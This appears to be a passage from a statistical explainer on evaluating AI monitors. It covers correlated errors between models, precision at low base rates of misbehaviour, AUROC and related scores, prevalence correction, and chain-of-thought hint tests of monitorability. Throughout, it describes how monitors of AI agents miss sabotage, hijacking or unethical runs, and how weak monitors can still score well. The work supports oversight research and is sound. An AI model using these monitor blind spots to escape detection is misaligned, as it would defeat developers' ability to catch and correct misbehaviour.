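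Kim and colleagues' measure is less affected than CAPA by the mix of easy and hard questions, because it looks only at questions that both models got wrong. Tempting wrong options can still raise agreement. The earlier example with one tempting option gave 59%, almost the same as the HELM average. But tempting options can't easily explain why two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Other pairs faced the same options and matched much less often.

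Comparing a correlation with zero can also mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But an unexpected outcome pushes the errors of everyone who forecast it in the same direction, so forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they work independently. For example, two forecasters who answer 50% to every yes-or-no question have perfectly correlated errors. A better baseline would be human forecasts on the same 568 questions.

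### Shared difficulty can look like a shared blind spot

Software engineers once hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs, but a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that the versions didn't fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee had developed a theory of these coincident errors in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises the explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone, so failures coincide even when people write the programs separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson test with programs written by AI agents and again rejected independence. Some programs written by different agents and in different programming languages failed on the same inputs.

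The same thing happens with questions. In each row below, two models are both 90% accurate overall. On any given question, both have the same chance of answering correctly, and given that chance, their errors are independent.

| Chance of a correct answer | Both right or both wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every question | 82% | 0 |
| 100% on half, 80% on half | 84% | 0.11 |
| 100% on four fifths, 50% on one fifth | 90% | 0.44 |
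| 100% on nine tenths, 0% on one tenth | 100% | 1 |

In the second row, the models always agree on the easy half. On the harder half they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so their overall agreement is (100% + 68%) / 2, or 84%. Error consistency is then (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.11. Under the null, every question is equally hard, so the extra two points count as similarity between the models.

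Geirhos and colleagues didn't regard this as a fault, because they wanted to know whether two systems "find the same individual stimuli difficult or easy", as evidence that they might use similar strategies. It becomes a problem when researchers interpret the score as evidence of blind spots from the models' shared training. Researchers still use the accuracy-only null. *HumanVQA* (2026), for example, compares visual question-answering models with simulated responders that have the same accuracy but err at random.

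Differences in question difficulty could also contribute to the trend with capability. Two models that guess at random on ten-option questions have an expected CAPA of 0. Suppose both improve to 90% accuracy on the easier half of the questions and keep guessing on the rest. If each model is treated as assigning probability 1 to the option it chooses, their CAPA rises to about 0.25, even though their errors on any given question are still independent.

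Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty was a confounder by grouping questions according to how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was roughly constant across the groups, rising slightly for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. But they averaged over models of all capabilities, so the check doesn't show whether similarity still rises with capability among equally hard questions.

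*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) retested the earlier findings against a null that accounts for question difficulty. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It also estimated a separate difficulty for each answer option, so the null also accounted for tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess correlations between models shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

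### What a null based on difficulty can hide

This doesn't settle the matter. In the last row of the table, both models always fail on the same tenth of the questions. Those questions might be hard for any model, or the two models might share a blind spot, and their answers would look the same either way. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that a null with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement between models.

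The risk is greatest when researchers estimate question difficulty from the same models they are testing. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. Correlations appeared after the researchers added other developers' models, some of which had answered those questions correctly. Similarly, 40 random forests, a simple type of prediction model, looked unrelated until the researchers included other types of model.

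Jo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose diverse models, decide in advance what the null should account for, and compare several reasonable nulls. In the Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that corresponded more closely to developers and model families than to subject skills, and concluded that some of the similarity was real. They could not tell whether the similarity in HELM, which includes fewer kinds of model, was real.

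Difficulty can instead be estimated from people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, from which Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

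effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

To separate the effect of difficulty from other causes, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.06. By the same formula, difficulty as measured by human disagreement would reduce nine votes to about 6.1. Something else accounted for the further drop to two. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

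Human disagreement is only a rough guide to which items are hard for models, so difficulty could still explain some of the remaining correlation. Some of the judges' "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation. If people find a case easy but every model gets it wrong, an overseer would want to count that as a shared blind spot.

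If 15 models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 98.7% of the time. In the Colombian law benchmark, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. The benchmark paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, which it says stop a vote from recovering answers the group "knows". If the benchmark's questions had four options, the 98.4% is no evidence that the group knows the answers, because random guessing would produce a slightly higher figure.

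The right null depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to add a second monitor needs to know how often both monitors miss the same misbehaviour, and shouldn't correct that figure for difficulty, because sabotage that both miss goes undetected whether the cause was a hard case or similar training. A null that includes difficulty is more useful for deciding whether a less similar monitor would help, since switching monitors won't catch cases that every available model misses.

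Choosing a monitor from a different model family may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the activations of 15 models and judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both members of a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, this rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A less similar monitor can also be less accurate, which may cancel the benefit.

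Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for how often the models accept the same false claim. This minimum can be far too low because it misses pairs on which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

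## What is an alarm worth when misbehaviour is rare?

When misbehaviour is rare, even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false, because there are far more harmless runs to flag by mistake than misbehaving runs to catch.

### Precision and likelihood ratios

Take a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs it flags, is 1 − 0.96, or 4%. If p is the base rate, true alarms make up sensitivity × p of all runs and false alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). This gives a formula for precision:

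precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Here is the same monitor reading 100,000 runs at three base rates.

| Base rate | Misbehaving runs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 95% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,920 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 3,996 | 2% |

If a developer tested this monitor on a balanced set, 95% of its alarms would be correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, the developer's staff would read about 50 false alarms for every true one.

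Dividing true alarms by false alarms gives a simpler version of the formula, in odds:

odds that an alarm is correct = [p / (1 − p)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds of misbehaviour before the monitor reads the run. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times more often the monitor flags a misbehaving run than a harmless one. For this monitor it is 0.80 / 0.04, or 20. At a base rate of 2%, the prior odds are 1 to 49. An alarm raises the odds to 20 to 49, a probability of 20/69, or 29%.

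In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) uses this relationship to criticise US courts' tools for predicting violent crime by defendants awaiting trial. For a flag to be right at least half the time at a base rate of p, the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − p) / p. That is 49 at a base rate of 2% and 99 at 1%, and the same formula gives 999 at 0.1%. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour would therefore need a false-positive rate of at most about 1.6% at a base rate of 2%, and about 0.08% at 0.1%.

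Better sensitivity helps only a little. If the monitor in the table caught every misbehaving run, its precision at a 2% base rate would rise only from 29% to 34%, whereas halving its false-positive rate would raise it to 45%. Pollanen also proves that recalibrating the scores, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk, leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at the corresponding threshold, because recalibration changes the scores but not the order of the cases.

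The 50% target makes more sense for courts than for AI developers. A defendant can lose their freedom because of a false flag, while a false alarm about an agent's run may take a reviewer a few minutes to check. At a base rate of 2%, a reviewer would find about one misbehaving run for every 3.5 alarms, compared with one for every 50 runs picked at random.

A second monitor can also help. If it too has a likelihood ratio of 20, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's on both kinds of run, two alarms on the same run raise the odds of misbehaviour to 400 to 49, a probability of 89%. Shared false alarms would lower this figure, and requiring both alarms would reduce sensitivity to 64%.

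Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect of the base rate with a detector whose alarms they could check against official records. The detector searched stock-index prices for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements. Its precision was 100% on the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, when every case was a real announcement, and 91% on the first Fridays of each month, when 82% were real. It was only 18.3% on business days 6 to 16, when about 10% were real, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted.

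The detector's false-positive rate was about 36%, which could not have been measured on the Federal Reserve dates because they included no false cases. The prediction also used the sensitivity measured on the business days, about 66%, compared with 90% on the Federal Reserve dates. A developer moving a monitor to new material can't assume that its sensitivity will stay the same either.

### Three sets of published figures

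Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of an agent's actions and flag runs in which an attacker has taken control. They audited eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

One of the detectors they tested had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold fixed on training data, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless runs, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Half the runs in the test set were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms were correct. If 2% of runs were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% would be correct, or about 250 false alarms for every true one.

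Precision also depended on the kind of harmless runs the detector was given. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 with only ordinary harmless runs and 0.039 with only hard negatives. The 0.076 figure is for a mixture in which 27% of harmless runs were hard negatives.

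Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of ordinary harmless runs and hard negatives matters as much as the base rate. In their data, replacing all the ordinary harmless runs with hard negatives lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from about 3.2% to 1%. That is a large effect, but a developer who has never measured the attack rate could easily be wrong about it by more than a factor of three.

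*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that a run will end in unethical behaviour. It reports each monitor's precision at a base rate of 8% and the share of unethical runs it misses. Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9% of them, but its precision was 34.9%. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 14%, so its precision on a balanced test set would have been about 86%. GPT-5.4 missed 30.8% and had a precision of 100.0%.

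The 8% is an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. If agents misbehave less often than that, even GPT-5.4's perfect precision may drop. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless runs could still have an underlying false-positive rate of 0.3%. With that rate and GPT-5.4's sensitivity, precision would be about 95% at a base rate of 8% but about 19% at a base rate of 0.1%.

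In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for runs in which an agent fails without an error message. They report a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set where 87% of runs were failures, so flagging every run would have given 0.87. At a false-positive rate of 10%, they calculate that precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and to 0.06 if 1% did. A stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 5%, would give 0.38 and 0.10 respectively.

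Even these lower figures are uncertain, because the test set contained only 21 successful runs. The counts imply that the "10%" threshold, which the researchers set on those same runs, produced two false alarms. With so few runs, the true false-positive rate could be between about 3% and 30%, so precision at a 5% failure rate could be between about 10% and 50%.

### What each score keeps and discards

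Researchers usually summarise a monitor's performance with one of four scores. These differ in what they ignore and in the value a monitor would get by rating cases at random.

| Score | What it measures | What it ignores | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the monitor ranks misbehaving cases above harmless ones | Base rate and choice of threshold | 0.5 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision, averaged as a falling threshold lets the monitor catch more cases | Choice of threshold | The base rate |
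| Balanced accuracy | The average of sensitivity and specificity at one threshold | Base rate, and which kind of error is more common | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate | The share of misbehaviour caught within a false-alarm budget | Base rate and all other thresholds | The false-positive rate |

The chance level in the last row follows the same reasoning as the prostate test, since flagging 5% of runs at random catches 5% of the misbehaving ones.

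The main argument for AUROC is that it doesn't change with the base rate, so researchers can compare results from test sets with different shares of misbehaviour. The precision-recall area does change. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, it was 0.523 at an attack rate of 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. A precision-recall area of 0.5 would be impressive at 2% but no better than chance on a balanced test set. AUROC also lets developers compare monitors before deciding how many alarms their staff can read. Abbasi and colleagues report AUROC alongside precision-recall results, citing work by McDermott and colleagues that questions the general preference for precision-recall when positives are rare.

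AUROC stays the same only if the kinds of cases stay the same. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, about chance level. One detector had reached 0.996 when trained on the second benchmark instead.

The case against AUROC is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. Suppose that 5% of harmless runs score higher than all the misbehaving runs, and the other 95% score lower than all of them. AUROC is 0.95, but the monitor catches no misbehaving runs at any false-positive rate below 5%.

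In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that read an agent's activations. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained unsafe behaviour. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as high as about 9%, and Gao describes the evidence as insufficient. On two other benchmarks, the monitor with the higher AUROC (0.957 against 0.935) had the lower sensitivity at its 5% threshold (64% against 72%), although the tasks were different.

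Two versions of the same monitor can also have nearly equal AUROCs but very different false-alarm rates. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, with two different models. The AUROCs were 0.930 and 0.934. Under the monitor's own alarm rule, one version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the other 3.8%. If 2% of runs were attacks, their precisions would be 0.096 and 0.320, respectively.

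Balanced accuracy does evaluate actual alarms, but it penalises missing a given share of misbehaving runs and flagging the same share of harmless ones equally. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% has a balanced accuracy of 0.88, and so does one with these figures reversed. At a base rate of 2%, 29% of the first monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with 9% of the second's. Correcting balanced accuracy for chance gives sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the J used earlier to calculate how enriching a test set changes kappa.

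Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate comes closest to describing how a developer would use a monitor. Dividing sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which can be combined with any base rate to calculate precision. But the threshold has to maintain the intended false-positive rate on new data. In Gao's test, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-positive rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

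Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Gao calculates that developers need at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5% or less. The same formula gives about 3,700 cases for the 0.08% limit that a monitor with 80% sensitivity needs at a base rate of 0.1%.

The false-positive rate must also be measured per unit that people will review, such as an action or a whole run. If a monitor checks ten actions in each run and has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it will raise at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless runs, assuming the errors are independent. A developer who reports "5%" without saying whether it is per action or per run could be understating reviewers' work by a factor of eight.

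As with kappa, researchers can calculate precision at a realistic base rate from an enriched test set. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC with precision at a fixed threshold and several stated base rates. They used their full test set for this, but in an earlier version of the study they had discarded attacks until only 2% of the runs were attacks, which made the confidence interval for the precision-recall area about 2.5 times as wide.

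### Estimating the true rate from alarm counts

Developers may want to know how often a model misbehaves without having people check every run. The alarm rate alone is misleading because it combines true and false alarms:

alarm rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way:

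estimated base rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the monitor with 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity flags 5% of runs, the estimated rate of misbehaviour is 0.01 / 0.76, or about 1.3%. Reporting the 5% alarm rate instead would overstate misbehaviour almost fourfold.

This is the general formula for chance correction in another form. The null baseline is 4%, the share of runs the monitor would flag if none contained misbehaviour. The maximum is 80%, the share it would flag if all of them did. An alarm rate of 5% is 1.3% of the way from the baseline to the maximum.

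*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same correction for AI judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a human-labelled sample. Sometimes the correction hardly changes the result. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents and found them in 26.1%, or 26.5% after correction. The paper attributes the small difference to the classifier's high specificity of 94.2%, but the base rate also matters. At 26.5%, the classifier would miss flaws in 4.6% of all add-ons and wrongly report them in 4.3%, so the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If the same classifier had flagged 7% of add-ons, the corrected figure would have been only 1.6%.

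### When specificity is uncertain

The correction is least reliable when misbehaviour is rare, because the estimate then depends on a small difference between the alarm rate and the false-positive rate. The figures below show the rate of misbehaviour implied by a 5% alarm rate if sensitivity is 80% and specificity varies slightly.

| Specificity | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
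| 96% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 0% |
| 94% | −1.4% |

By contrast, keeping specificity at 96% and changing sensitivity from 70% to 90% only moves the estimate from 1.5% to 1.2%.

Suppose developers measured specificity on 200 harmless runs, and the monitor flagged eight of them. The estimated specificity is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 98%, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. Using 10,000 harmless runs would narrow that range to between 0.8% and 1.8%. But if people could label 10,000 runs chosen at random from ordinary use, they could count the misbehaviour directly and get an even narrower interval. The correction saves work only when developers can reuse the measured specificity, for example from month to month.

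An early COVID-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. About 1.5% of people tested positive for antibodies, and the test's estimated false-positive rate was 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that, after accounting for uncertainty about the test, the probability distribution for the true rate of antibodies had a second peak at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reports that the survey's revised interval for this rate was 0.7% to 1.8%, while other researchers' reanalyses gave 0.3% to 2.1%.

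Published confidence intervals can understate this uncertainty. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the Rogan-Gladen correction treats sensitivity and specificity as known and often gives negative estimates. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common methods for calculating a confidence interval for the corrected estimate also treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval method allows for uncertainty in both but is known to perform poorly.

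Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever its classifier's positive rate falls below 3.2%, the measured false-positive rate. The 3.2% figure comes from three errors in 94 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 9%. A reported zero should come with an upper limit, since the true rate may be above zero but too low for the classifier to distinguish from it.

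In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest measures rare violations. They warn that if 0.1% of content views involve a violation, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. They normally report the uncorrected rate and apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For the monitor above, the false-positive rate is four fifths of the measured rate, so a correction is necessary, but the corrected rate is too sensitive to specificity to be trusted without a very large validation sample.

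A larger sample won't help if the harmless runs change. Suppose developers measure the hijacked-agent detector's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless runs and get 11.8%. Later, hard negatives make up 12% of the harmless runs, and there are no attacks. The detector will flag about 15% of runs, and the Rogan-Gladen correction will give an attack rate of 4.9%. Dobi and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring error rates on samples from the same stream of content, and by treating sudden rises as suspect until they have investigated them.

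Having people check the alarms also avoids relying on specificity. If the monitor flags 500 of 10,000 runs and reviewers confirm 105, dividing 105 by the monitor's sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of about 131 misbehaving runs, or 1.3%. The 95% interval is about 1.1% to 1.6% if the sensitivity is treated as known. Reviewers read 500 runs instead of thousands. This method still needs a reliable estimate of sensitivity, which requires finding misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

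Neither method works if the monitor can't detect the problem at all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. When it equals zero, the monitor flags misbehaving and harmless runs equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case. An automated quality gate for an AI agent that takes food and drink orders passed all 100 test conversations in a batch, but people then found 23 distinct defects in them. Part of the cause was that the gate ignored the AI judge's notes and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. The gate's zero alarms could not distinguish an agent that worked perfectly from one that failed in every conversation,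 and people discovered the defects only by reading conversations that had passed.

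## How is chance removed from tests of whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced it?

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can detect only what the reasoning reveals. To measure how much it reveals, researchers add something, usually a hint, to the prompt to change the model's answers, then check whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence from the reasoning. They remove chance by estimating how often the model would have given the same answer without the hint. This is harder than correcting agreement for chance, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. The score that OpenAI introduced for this purpose, which other researchers have adopted, can also be high for a monitor that has no information about the hint's influence.

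### An early score that tracked accuracy

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed a simple measure of unfaithfulness: the share of multiple-choice questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They argued that if the answer stays the same, the reasoning was unnecessary and probably an after-the-fact justification. They tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 13-billion-parameter model scored as the most faithful.

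A model can also repeat an answer because it favours a particular letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected for this in three families of open models. Without any chain of thought, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model still picked the same letter. They then divided:

normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers that stay the same with reasoning / share of letters that stay the same after shuffling

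Small models, which had looked very unfaithful, looked much less so after normalisation. But the normalised score tracked accuracy. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score and 74% in the normalised one (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues concluded that the score was too crude a measure of faithfulness.

The formula itself accounts for some of this. Here is what it gives for three extreme models on questions with four options.

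| Model | Same answer with reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The model that is always right picks the correct option wherever it moves, so it keeps the same letter only a quarter of the time. It gets the worst possible score even if its reasoning accurately describes how it solved each problem. Subtracting the baseline, as kappa does, would still give this model the worst score. Two answers can match simply because both are correct, just as two models can agree because both know the answer.

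### Wrong answers as a baseline

Accuracy also causes problems for newer measures. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning against the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark with reasoning from four models. The labels divide as follows.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
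| Right answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Suppose a detector flags a case as unfaithful exactly when the answer is wrong. It catches 233 of the 340 unfaithful cases (69%) and flags 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%). The AUROC of a detector with only yes-or-no output is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which here is about 0.70.

On the 633 cases that had data for every metric, knowing that the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696. The best purpose-built metric scored 0.651, a gap small enough to be luck, and the other metrics scored 0.49 to 0.63. Only an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, beat the wrong-answer baseline, with an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.703 on the full set. Correcting the judge's score against the usual chance level of 0.5 gives 0.56, but correcting it against 0.703 gives only 0.27.

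The metric with 0.651 also reached that score only when its scores were reversed. It deletes one step of the reasoning at a time and measures how much the model's probability for its final answer changes. The theory is that the answer should depend on the reasoning if the reasoning is faithful. Used as intended, the metric had an AUROC of 0.349, well below chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can recover when a step is missing, whereas a made-up justification may be more tightly tied to its answer.

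Whether an answer is wrong is a useful null baseline, though it can't be used as a detector in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. The simplest way to remove its effect is to test right and wrong answers separately. On right answers, the three best metrics had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 and the judge had 0.830. On wrong answers, which contain most of the unfaithful reasoning, the judge fell to 0.679 and no metric was detectably above chance, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that the metrics could still have a modest ability. Pooling four models slightly inflated the judge's 0.679, since its AUROC on each model separately was between 0.60 and 0.66.

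Human labels may be part of the problem, since a reader who sees a wrong answer might be more likely to call the reasoning behind it unfaithful. The hint test doesn't need anyone to label the reasoning in advance.

### How the hint test works

Researchers run a model many times on the same question, with and without a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". A monitor then reads each chain of thought and decides whether the hint influenced the answer. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the version of the test that OpenAI released in April 2026. They call the property it measures monitorability and distinguish it from faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may leave out 2 × 2 = 4, so its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing step can still follow it.

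Suppose the model answers B on 30% of runs without the hint and on 60% with it. Out of 100 hinted runs, 60 give the hinted answer, and about 30 would have done so anyway. The hint therefore caused at least 30 of the 60. It may have caused more, because a hint can also put a model off the answer on some runs where it would otherwise have chosen B. The minimum share of hinted answers due to the hint is

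R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ is the rate without it. Here R is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 0.5.

A good monitor should flag at least this share of the hinted answers. OpenAI's score gives full marks to any monitor that does:

adjusted sensitivity = min(1, sensitivity / R)

Sensitivity here is measured on hinted runs, as the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags. Without the adjustment, a perfect monitor that flagged exactly the 30 answers caused by the hint would score only 50%.

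The score also needs to penalise false alarms. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that researchers measure specificity separately with and without the hint, so that a monitor can't do well merely by staying silent when there is no hint. *OwlSight* (2026) gives the same full formula:

score = adjusted sensitivity × √(specificity on hinted runs with another answer × specificity on runs without the hint)

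OpenAI calls the product of sensitivity and specificity g-mean², because it is the square of their geometric mean. These invented counts show how it works.

| | Runs | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hint, hinted answer | 60 | 24 |
| Hint, another answer | 40 | 4 |
| No hint | 100 | 5 |

The monitor's sensitivity is 40%, so its adjusted sensitivity is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.80. The two specificities are 90% and 95%, with a geometric mean of 0.92. The score is 0.74.

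The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that g-mean², the product of sensitivity and specificity, is meant to separate monitorability from how often the model misbehaves. F1, a common alternative that combines precision and sensitivity, doesn't separate the two. If 90% of cases are positive, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95, but its g-mean² is 0 because its specificity is 0.

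Researchers don't all use the same version of the score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes g-mean² as simply sensitivity times specificity. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) follows the MonitorBench benchmark and uses adjusted sensitivity with no specificity term, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score. Using one monitor to compare several models could still be informative, but only if its false-alarm rate is about the same for all of them.

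### What would a blind monitor score?

A monitor that always raises an alarm and one that never does both get a g-mean² of 0. A monitor that raises alarms at random scores higher, so 0 is not the null baseline. The calculation that follows is not from OpenAI or the papers that use its score.

Suppose a monitor ignores the reasoning and flags each run with probability q. Its sensitivity is q, and both specificities are 1 − q. Its score is therefore

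blind score = min(1, q/R) × (1 − q)

Raising q above R only lowers the score, because adjusted sensitivity has already reached 1. Below R, the score is q(1 − q)/R, which is highest when q is 0.5. The best rate is therefore q = R if R is 0.5 or less, and q = 0.5 if R is higher. The highest blind score is

1 − R, if R is at most 0.5

0.25 / R, if R is more than 0.5

| R | Best alarm rate | Highest blind score |
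|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.25 |

In the example, where R is 0.5, a monitor that flips a fair coin scores 0.5. With that as the null baseline, the invented monitor's score of 0.74 is corrected to 0.48. If the blind monitor must instead flag 28% of hinted runs, the same share as the invented monitor, the baseline falls to 0.40 and the corrected score rises to 0.56.

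Language models used as monitors don't usually flag reasoning at random, but they might flag any reasoning that mentions the hint, whether or not the hint mattered. Suppose the monitored model mentions the hint in half of the hinted runs, equally often when it gives the hinted answer and when it doesn't. In runs without a hint, it has no hint to mention, so the monitor's specificity on those runs is perfect. The monitor's score is 1 × √(0.5 × 1), or 0.71, almost as high as the 0.74 in the example, even though its flags don't indicate whether the hint changed the answer.

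This monitor scores above the coin flipper because of its specificity on the runs without a hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves that term out of its version of the score because it hardly varied between the models compared. Under that version, the monitor that flags mentions would score 0.5.

Random flagging scores highest when hints are weak. If a hint raises the share of runs giving the hinted answer from 27% to 30%, R is 0.1, and flagging one run in ten at random gives a score of 0.90. A reader can't tell whether an average score of 0.7 over many questions is impressive without knowing R for those questions.

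### Bounds on what the monitor really catches

Adjusted sensitivity is a best-case estimate. In the example, the monitor flagged 24 of the 60 hinted answers, and at least 30 of the 60 were due to the hint. If all 24 flagged answers were among those 30, the monitor caught 80% of them, which is its adjusted sensitivity. But all 24 could instead have been among the other 30, in which case it caught none.

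Fu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a pair of bounds. They define causal recall as the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags, where an answer is hint-caused if the model gives it with the hint and would not have given it without. Then

max(0, (sensitivity + R − 1) / R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, sensitivity / R)

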